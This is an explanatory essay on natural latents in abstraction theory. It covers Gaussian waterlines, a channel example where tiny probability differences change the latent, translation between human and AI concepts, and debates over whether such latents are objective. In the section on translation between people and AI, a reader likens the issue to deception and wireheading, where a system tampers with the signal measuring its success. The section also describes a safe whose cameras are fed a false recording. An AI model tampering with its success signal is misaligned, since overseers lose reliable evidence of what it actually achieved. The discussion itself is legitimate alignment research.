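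Real sensors usually record many features at once. When Alice and Bob each have a Gaussian list of measurements, canonical correlation analysis recodes each list separately so that each of Alice's components correlates with only one of Bob's. This recoding is harmless because it never mixes Alice's data with Bob's.

Suppose three pairs of components have correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Sula and Gastpar showed that the simplest latent for a given mediation error reduces every correlation above a certain level to that level and ignores any pair whose correlation is already below it. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* calls this level the "waterline". The table shows how many bits the latent carries about each pair.

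| Waterline | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.83 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 1.68 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.59 |

As the permitted error grows, the latent loses the third component, then the second and finally the first. *Common Information Components Analysis* (Gastpar and Sula, 2020) uses this to decide how many components to keep when summarizing two sets of data.

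*Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* combines this result with the fact that correlations between observers tend to fade with distance. It predicts that as observers move apart, their shared concepts will lose components one at a time instead of becoming blurred. The table supports only part of this prediction. The number of components falls in steps, but each component blurs before it disappears, because the latent's information about it shrinks smoothly to zero.

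The author acknowledges that the world is not even approximately Gaussian. Correlations capture all the dependence between Gaussian variables but can miss other kinds of dependence. Gastpar and Sula give an example in which Alice has a bit S and a random bit U, while Bob has a noisy copy of S and a random bit V. Alice records U and whether S matches U, and Bob records V and whether his copy matches V. Any two of the four recorded bits are independent, so canonical correlation analysis finds nothing in common between the two records. But Alice can still recover S from her two bits, and Bob can recover his copy from his, so their records are still dependent.

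### When the predictions differ

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that translation between Alice and Bob can fail badly if they make different predictions about the observables, even when they agree on what the observables are.

Let X1 be a random million-bit message sent through a communication channel, and let X2 be the output. If the channel works, X2 is an exact copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is a million unrelated random bits. Alice assigns a probability of 2^−50, about one in 10^15, to the channel being broken. Bob assigns that same probability to the channel working.

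Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in either direction. When the message arrives intact, for example, Bob's probability for that outcome is lower than Alice's by a factor of about 2^50. Yet they can use very different latents:

| | Latent | Mediation error | Largest redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | The message X1 | 0 | Under a billionth of a bit |
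| Bob | A constant | Under a billionth of a bit | 0 |

Each latent is almost perfectly natural under its owner's predictions, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

Longer messages make the gap larger. The errors are roughly the length of the message multiplied by 2^−50, so even a trillion-bit message would give errors of only about a thousandth of a bit. The divergence between the distributions would still be 50 bits. So no bound based on this divergence alone can limit how much the latents differ in content.

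#### Is this really a problem?

Several people who discussed the example doubted it was a defect. One argued that a small amount of evidence should sometimes transform how we model a system, as when a short paper reports an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain. Another expected such sudden changes at phase transitions but hoped they would be rare. Someone also suggested judging how close two distributions are by whether they lead to the same actions.

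These are good reasons not to expect Alice and Bob to have the same concept. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it means each of them considers the other's expectation almost impossible. If the channel stays in the same condition, one test message would be enough to settle the matter for both of them.

Another participant thought that realistic agents would keep the two hypotheses separate, find a latent for each and then weigh them against each other. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives a related bound for a latent defined the same way under every hypothesis. The latent's redundancy error under one hypothesis is at most its error under the mixture divided by that hypothesis's probability. If the mixture error is 0.01 bits and a hypothesis has probability 0.3, the error under that hypothesis is at most 0.033 bits. With the same mixture error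 and a probability of 2^−50, the bound is about 10^13 bits, which is too large to be useful here.

#### A partial repair

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* partly fixes this with the resampling method from *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*. Using her own probabilities, Alice draws a new X1 from its distribution given X2, and a new X2 from its distribution given X1. The pair of new values is her latent, and it nearly always contains the message. Bob does the same with his own probabilities and nearly always gets random noise.

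The two latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the data. But if we show Alice and Bob the same value of the latent, their conclusions about X1 and X2 differ by only about 100 bits on average. They disagree about which values of the latent to expect, but largely agree about what each value implies.

A simpler latent that works for both of them shows why this is possible. Let Λ be the message if X1 and X2 match, and the word "broken" if they don't. Given Λ, the observables are either fixed or almost exactly independent. Alice can guess Λ from X1 alone by assuming that the channel works, and Bob can guess it by assuming that it doesn't. Each is wrong with probability about 2^−50, so all the errors are far below a billionth of a bit under both distributions. Alice and Bob can therefore use the same rule to calculate Λ, although Alice expects the result to be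 a message and Bob expects it to be "broken". However, we had to know both hypotheses in advance to write this rule.

The resampling method doesn't require that knowledge, and a later addition to the same post proves a bound for any two distributions. The bound includes a factor equal to the number of observables, so it is weak when there are many. This matters less if the agents compare only a few observables at a time, and two are enough when the redundancy is strong.

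Another solution is to assume the environment has one true distribution and require both agents' latents to be approximately natural over it. The latents would then have to meet the same standard, but neither agent could check this directly, because neither can observe the whole distribution.

### Translation between people and AI systems

Wentworth and Lorell advise a person and an AI system to look for parts of the world that have natural latents and to use words for those latents. The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists in principle. The person and the AI system still have to work out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell give similar advice to scientists who want their concepts to survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives as an approximation within general relativity. If the old theory correctly predicts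 two parts of the world, its natural latents over them must be functions of whatever a new theory uses to explain how those parts are related.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the theorem to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Suppose Alice regards a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and a network has learned to make the same predictions about them. A researcher then looks for activations (numbers that the network calculates internally) with one or both of the natural latent properties over the first 100 rolls and the next 100:

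| What the researcher finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| Activations that mediate between the two sets of rolls | They contain the die's bias, and perhaps more |
| Activations that either set of rolls reveals | The bias determines them, but they may contain less than the bias |
| Activations with both properties | They are the bias under another name |

All three conclusions are approximate. In the second row, for example, the activations might record only how often the die shows a 1 or a 2.

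The researcher doesn't need to know how the network itself divides the data. By the result about pairs of regions, finding one pair is enough if the activations mediate between the two regions and each region reveals the human concept. Because the researcher can choose which regions to test, the need for shared observables is much less restrictive in interpretability.

The same post connects the theorem to human values. People care about friends, trees and the theatre, which are latents in their models of the world, not descriptions of quantum fields. An AI system meant to pursue people's goals therefore needs internal variables that match these latents, and its own goals must depend on those variables. Recording what people mean by their words is not enough. According to the post, natural latents are a basic tool for this task, and everyday concepts such as cars will probably require several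 latents that are natural over different variables.

A reader pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables that people learn very little from. The reply was that this is allowed, because the two agents need to agree only on the parts of the world they are comparing. The reader then asked whether this works only if the latents that make those parts independent are all we care about. The reader also saw a resemblance to deception and wireheading, in which a system tampers with the signal meant to measure its success.

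Suppose a person and an AI system both predict the pictures from two cameras that watch a safe, and someone plays the same false recording into both cameras. The natural latent over the pictures is then the content of the recording. The person and the system can translate that concept perfectly between their models, but the person wanted to know whether the money was still in the safe, and neither picture shows that.

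## Whether natural latents are objective

Many people who work on natural latents hope that they belong to the world and not to whoever observes it. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* quotes a dialogue by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which an imaginary version of Wentworth suspects that concepts have a common format that is "a fairly objective fact about the math of the territory". A sceptic could use the dependence on observables to argue the opposite:

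1. A latent is natural only over a particular list of observables.
2. The observer chooses the list.
3. Different lists have different natural latents.
4. Natural latents therefore belong to the observer, not to the world.

Natural latents are defined relative to a list of observables, but different lists don't always have different latents. If several variables have an exact natural latent in the strong sense, every way of grouping them into two or more blocks gives the same latent. Distant regions of one gas also give the same temperature. Someone who doubts that natural latents are objective therefore has to show, for each latent, that some reasonable list would have changed it.

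It is also only partly true that the observer chooses the list. In an online discussion, someone suggested that pressure is natural only for observers who care about large-scale patterns, not for one who cares where a single particle is. Another person replied that observers don't decide what they can distinguish, because that depends on the precision of their senses. Chaos also means that pressure, temperature and volume are still the best available guide to where the particle will be much later. Both people agreed that an observer with different senses might need different summaries. The list then depends more on the observer's body, which is part of the world, than on any decision, although scientists do decide what to measure.

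The sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. The distance between two cities depends on which cities we pick, but we don't decide what that distance is. Similarly, if we choose (S, A) and (S, B) as our observables, we can't then make A their natural latent. The sceptic has a stronger case if "objective" means more than that the answer isn't up to us once we've chosen the observables. The word can express at least four claims.

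| Name | Claim |
|---|---|
| Determinacy | The observables and their joint distribution fix the natural latent |
| Privilege | The world makes some observables the right ones |
| Invariance | Every admissible list of observables has the same natural latent |
| Convergence | Capable agents will choose similar observables |

An abstraction could be objectively correct without every agent converging on it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that questions convergence, allows that general relativity might be the objectively correct way to think about gravity. An agent that doesn't care about gravity or can't do the mathematics might still never arrive at it.

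### Determinacy and whose probabilities they are

Where exact natural latents exist, the uniqueness theorem determines the information they contain, but not the form it takes. Approximate natural latents can differ by only a few bits if their errors are small. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a detailed review of Wentworth's earlier work, illustrates the difference between information and form with a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A variable and its scrambled version contain the same information, so they count as the same latent, but someone with only the scrambled version can't in practice work out the original.

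The joint distribution raises a harder problem. Wentworth and Lorell take it from the models two agents have learned, so its probabilities may describe what an agent believes. Suppose Carol and Dave observe the same two blocks of 500 coin flips. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias, while Dave made the coin and knows that it lands heads 70% of the time. Carol's approximate natural latent is the bias. For Dave the blocks are independent, so his natural latent is a constant. Their natural latents differ even though neither agent is mistaken.

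Some differences in belief leave the latent unchanged. Whether each observable determines a variable exactly depends only on which combinations of values are possible, not on how probable they are. Suppose Alice treats S, A and B as independent fair bits. Bob thinks S is 1 with probability 0.9, and that A and B are each 1 with probability 0.8 when S is 1 and 0.5 when S is 0, independently given S. Alice assigns probability 0.125 to all three bits being 1, and Bob assigns 0.576. They disagree about the probability of every other combination too, but S is the exact natural latent over (S, A) and (S, B) for both of them.

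In general, two agents have the same exact natural latent if they consider the same combinations possible and both treat the observables as independent within each cluster of the support graph. They can disagree about the probability of each cluster and the probabilities within it. However, someone who already knows that S is 1 rules out half of the combinations, so their latent is a constant. Approximate latents are more fragile because very small probabilities can matter, as they did for the two people who disagreed about whether a channel was broken.

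Defining natural latents with actual frequencies instead of beliefs still requires choosing a population. If half of a laboratory's gas containers are at 10°C and half are at 20°C, and we pick one at random, its temperature is a natural latent over two regions of the container, with one bit of entropy. If we pick only from the 10°C containers, the temperature is a constant. Determinacy is therefore true, but we have to specify the population or the state of knowledge along with the observables.

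### Relative, but not up to us

The best reply to the sceptic is that natural latents are relative to observables in the way that velocity is relative to a reference frame. A train can be moving at 100 km/h relative to the track and be at rest relative to a seated passenger. We choose the reference frame, but the train's velocity in that frame isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, "S is natural over (S, A) and (S, B)" is true even if someone would rather use other observables. Two people who seem to disagree about the natural latent may just be using different observables without saying so.

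Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) take a similar position on causes in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*. Suppose we describe a forest fire with three variables: whether lightning struck, whether an arsonist dropped a match, and whether the forest burned. We chose those variables, but the world determines whether lightning or a match alone is enough to start a fire, or whether it takes both. In principle, we could find out by removing the match and seeing whether the forest still burns.

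Halpern and Hitchcock write that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", and they accept that some judgments are therefore partly subjective. After a traffic accident, an engineer might blame the road, an educator the driver's training, and a sociologist the nearby pub. With suitable variables, the same framework can support each answer. Halpern and Hitchcock would therefore agree with the sceptic that "the cause" of the accident is partly subjective, but not that the effect of rebuilding the road is. We can likewise distinguish "the natural latent", which depends on a choice of observables, from "the natural latent over these observables", where that choice has already been made.

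The philosopher Daniel Dennett's paper *Real Patterns* (1991) is also relevant to whether the existence of many latents makes them subjective. For Dennett, a pattern is real if we can use it to describe the data in fewer bits than a complete listing takes. Two people can find different patterns in the same data, and both patterns can be real.

The earlier record contains two copies of S, plus A and B. Listing all of it takes four bits, but three are enough because the copies match. If the observables are (S, A) and (S, B), describing them separately takes four bits, and we save one by stating their natural latent, S, only once. If we instead put both copies of S in one observable, the copies still match and we still save one bit, but the match no longer produces a nontrivial natural latent.

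The comparison with velocity has limits. If we know a train's velocity in one frame and how a second frame is moving relative to the first, we can calculate its velocity in the second, but we can't convert natural latents between groupings this way. In the example of three bits shared in pairs, someone who knows only that (A, C) is the latent for one grouping needs the joint distribution to work out the latent for another.

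The relational reply is also not enough by itself, because every function of the data is natural over some pair of observables, including many functions that nobody would call concepts. To distinguish temperature from an arbitrary function of the molecules, we need a reason to prefer some observables over others.

### Does the world prefer some observables?

One of Chan and colleagues' main criticisms is that natural latents depend on the choice of variables. They say reasonable choices can give different results, because simple changes of variables can remove all the redundant information. Their example is a pair of particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. Physicists could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance vector between the particles.

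For example, suppose both particles are near +10 or both are near −10, and each position has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. The particles' side is then an almost perfect one-bit natural latent over the two positions. Switching to the centre of mass and the separation makes the observables independent, as the sum and difference did earlier, so the natural latent becomes a constant.

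Chan and colleagues think it is unclear which description is right. They say that even if most practical problems have one intuitively correct choice, we have no good theory for finding it. Their view supports the sceptic's premise that different lists of observables have different latents, and it challenges the idea that one list is privileged. But it doesn't commit them to the conclusion that latents belong to the observer.

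One reply to the critics was that locality would rule out mixing the states of distant patches of spacetime. One critic answered that a centre of mass and a set of distances from it are a reasonable description of many particles. The critic also pointed out that a series of overlapping local changes can add up to one that involves many variables. The row of 100 spins supports this objection, because comparing each spin with its neighbour was enough to remove the whole natural latent.

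#### Natural properties and "grue"

The best-known defence of privilege is David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He argued that a few properties are perfectly natural. Things that share them really resemble each other, and physicists try to list them. Other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions are in terms of these. If this is right, an observer can choose badly, and the choice premise is much weaker.

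Lewis's ranking of properties by naturalness could favour the positions of two particles over mixtures such as 2P1 + P2. But it doesn't rank ways of grouping observables, and natural latents depend on those too. Even if A, B and C were all perfectly natural, the three ways of merging the observables that share them would still have three different natural latents.

Nelson Goodman was much less hopeful that any choice of terms is privileged. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about the rest. The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make "green" more basic, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention the date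 to define "green". Positions and mixtures of positions are symmetric in the same way, since each can be defined in terms of the other.

Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have already used in many successful predictions. This supports the premise that the choice of words comes from us, although a community's long history makes it much less arbitrary than a whim. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) objects that we can't easily say when two past hypotheses count as the same one, or how to count their successes.

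The same paper questions whether natural kinds (categories that reflect real divisions in nature) can do better. It seems very hard to explain why "quark" is more natural than many concepts like "grue". If "natural" just means "suitable for prediction", we can't use it to work out which concepts are suitable. The paper relies more on what we can measure directly, but says that this is not enough either.

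#### Rules for choosing variables

We might not need perfectly natural properties to show that some choices are better than others. Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, observes that researchers who use different variables can reach different causal conclusions about the same system. He still assumes that some choices are better for causal analysis, and defends criteria based on interventions. If such criteria work, the sceptic can't conclude from these differences that all choices are equally good.

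Halpern and Hitchcock say that separate variables should not stand for logically related events, a rule that helps with one of the strangest cases. For example, "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" should not be separate variables, because no intervention could make the second true and the first false.

This rule excludes a file and its checksum as a pair of observables if "checksum" means the result of a calculation on the file, because we can't change that result without changing the file. But if the checksum is printed on a label, we can change the label without changing the file, so the rule allows the pair. This distinction is sensible, since the label and the file are separate objects that happen to agree. The rule does not help with the two particles, however, because we can change their centre of mass without changing their separation, and vice versa.

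Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking whether a conclusion stays the same as we add variables. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that includes only the throws and the broken bottle counts both throws as causes. If we add variables for whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw counts as a cause. They worry that a conclusion might keep switching as the model grows, and they would trust one that stops changing.

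Adding observables either leaves an exact natural latent unchanged or destroys it, and once it is gone, further additions can't bring it back. This is because dropping an observable preserves a natural latent, so if the longer list has one, it must also be the natural latent of the shorter list. This makes the test easy to apply, but we still have to decide which additions are relevant, since adding an unrelated coin toss would destroy any latent except a constant.

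### The same latent from every admissible description

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal that a fact is objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations. In special relativity, the length of an object depends on the observer's motion, but the spacetime interval between two events doesn't. Suppose two flashes occur five seconds apart at the same place. For someone moving past at 60% of the speed of light, they are 6.25 seconds apart in time and 3.75 light-seconds apart in space. In these units the squared interval is the same for both observers:

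6.25² − 3.75² = 25 = 5².

Whether natural latents pass Nozick's test depends almost entirely on which transformations count as admissible. Every natural latent passes if we may only recode each observable separately, but none passes if we may recode all the data together. Temperature passes if we may only exchange one pair of well-separated regions for another in the same gas. Physicists have experimental reasons for the transformations they use in relativity, but nobody has found an equally well-supported set for observables.

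*Against All Likelihood* also suggests reversing the problem by asking which variables appear in laws that stay the same. Natural latents can't yet settle this. *The Plan* lists high-level laws among the unsolved problems, because natural latents might help us identify which variables belong in the laws of a gas or a circuit but give us little information about how those variables are related.

Other familiar judgments fail the test too. The philosopher David Miller showed in *The Accuracy of Predictions* (1975) that the choice of quantities can determine which of two false predictions is more accurate. The two particles from the section on recoding, where C = 2P1 + P2 and D = P1 + 2P2, illustrate this.

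| | P1 | P2 | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Alice's prediction | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Bob's prediction | 4 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Size of Alice's error | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Size of Bob's error | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Alice is closer on both positions, but Bob is closer on both C and D. Miller's result strengthens the premise that different lists give different answers, because it extends the problem far beyond natural latents. It also makes the sceptic's conclusion harder to accept, because if dependence on the choice of quantities makes something subjective, then the accuracy of a prediction is subjective too. A completely correct prediction is still correct in both descriptions.

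#### How much independence should we ask for?

The gas is still the strongest case for invariance. Because it is chaotic, any observer with limited precision is soon left with only a few useful quantities, such as energy. *The Plan* calls this a property of the physical gas that holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

*Cosmology as Representation* (2026) gives a reason to think that limits like the one on precision are compatible with objectivity. Cosmologists can see only part of the universe, through noisy instruments, so which features they can distinguish depends on their situation. The paper calls a feature objective if it is stable across all admissible representations within such a domain. A stricter standard would require a point of view that no possible observer could have.

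This is a reasonable standard for energy, because we know from physics which observers are possible, and chaos affects all of them. We can't apply it as easily to dogs or chairs, because we have no comparable account of which descriptions to allow.

### Books on a shelf

Wentworth and Lorell don't expect all agents to use the same concepts. They compare choosing concepts to taking books off a shelf, where "the environment (not the agent) is the librarian". On this view, the sceptic is right that observers choose their concepts, but wrong about the range of choices, because the environment determines which concepts are available.

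The idea that agents choose from a common set of concepts assumes that those concepts are discrete. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no theorem excluded a continuous range of concepts, and they used a rotating gear as an example. One agent might track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but agents could also track any weighted sum of the two, with weights that vary smoothly.

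The uniqueness theorem rules out a continuum of natural latents for a fixed list of observables, but not if the list can vary. Suppose a gauge displays some weighted sum of a gear's speed and temperature. If the observables are the gear's full state and the gauge reading, the natural latent is that weighted sum, and each setting of the weights gives a different one. The natural latents available to agents therefore form a discrete set only if such gauges are rare in the environments agents encounter. That they are rare is a plausible empirical claim, but it doesn't follow from the definition of a natural latent.

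#### Why agents might take the same books

Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect similar choices. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system that has to predict some things from others but can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest redund, so it suits a system that has to keep working when any one input is missing. They also cite evidence that convergence is common. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things that words could refer to. Neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize.

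*Abstractions are not Natural* argues instead that agents converge on the same concepts because they have similar senses, surroundings, limitations and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera, for example, won't form the concept of blue. The essay claims that for any concept, one could design a system that would lack it.

One reply was that greater ability can make up for different senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they built instruments that detect them, and both became useful concepts. The same person said it would count against the hypothesis if agents with fairly general abilities but different goals didn't converge. A capable agent could do without natural abstractions, but only by using vastly more computation or data. The convergence claim is therefore about powerful, general-purpose agents, and a simple system that lacks a concept doesn't refute it.

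The essay's main example is a game on a six-by-six board of black or white squares. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another scores points for making the central 16 squares black and the rim white. Under pressure to be short, the first program would probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "centre" and "rim".

These categories differ, but they aren't natural latents of the starting board. If each square starts out black or white independently at random, the only natural latent is a constant. Agents can therefore need categories that no natural latent provides, which is a problem for convergence but not for determinacy.

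Once a program has played, any observer of the board could discover its goal, which began inside the program. Suppose we see a finished board and don't know which of the two programs produced it. The two final patterns differ in 18 of the 36 squares, nine in the left half and nine in the right. Which program played is an exact natural latent over the halves, because we can tell it from either half and it determines the whole board.

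#### Laws and other human inventions

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same point to laws, which seem to depend on us because people could adopt different ones. Many people, police forces and courts follow roughly the same laws, so the laws are redundant over them. Any natural latent over these people must include the laws, since it contains every redund. If such a latent exists, an alien that organized its model of these people around natural latents would therefore include the laws.

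The alien might persuade people to change their laws, but it couldn't change the laws by thinking about the same data differently. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar comparison with vehicles. Minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters, which manufacturers could blur only by putting enough intermediate vehicles on the road.

This example is a good answer to the suggestion that whatever people create must be subjective. It is a weaker argument for convergence, because it assumes that the alien compares people, police and courts. If the alien compared only samples of soil, it would have no reason to include the laws. Wentworth and Lorell also set mediation aside here, so they show that a natural latent would contain the laws but not that the laws are themselves a natural latent.

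People may agree less about social concepts than about physical ones. According to *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026), contact with the same physical objects may help keep people's concepts of natural kinds similar. The paper cites a brain study in which social concepts accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences between people.

#### Soares's doubts

Soares makes a different objection from Chan and colleagues, though these critics are often grouped together. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Soares (2023) mainly complains that one of Wentworth's early theorems needed infinitely many variables, so it did not apply to windows, of which there are finitely many. Another theorem assumed that a small summary of the data exists, which was what Soares wanted explained. In reply, Wentworth acknowledged underestimating how hard it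 would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

Later work partly answers these objections. The theorems about natural latents apply to as few as two observables and give explicit limits on the errors. They still don't explain why so many parts of the world have useful small summaries.

Soares's doubts about convergence don't depend on those theorems. Soares agrees that energy is special, because there is nothing better to use short of a perfect simulation of the gas. But a definition loose enough to include windows would probably admit a very large number of abstractions, and a mind's structure, training and goals would then heavily influence which ones it paid attention to. Two minds might rarely pick the same ones, even though the environment may determine which are available. A commenter on *The Plan* similarly expects love and humour to be natural concepts for people but less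 so for AI systems.

One response is that some latents are useful to far more agents than others. What all cats have in common is relevant wherever there are cats, while the genome of one cat matters mainly to those who deal with that cat. One objection is that the features cats share aren't necessarily the ones that matter most, since a mouse needs to know where the nearest cat is.

*Abstractions are not Natural* discusses making the disagreement measurable by testing whether small changes to an agent's goals produce only small changes in its concepts, and whether very different concepts require extremely different goals. This would give "natural" a definite meaning while still allowing for strange agents with strange concepts. We would need a way to measure how similar two sets of goals are, and another for two sets of concepts.
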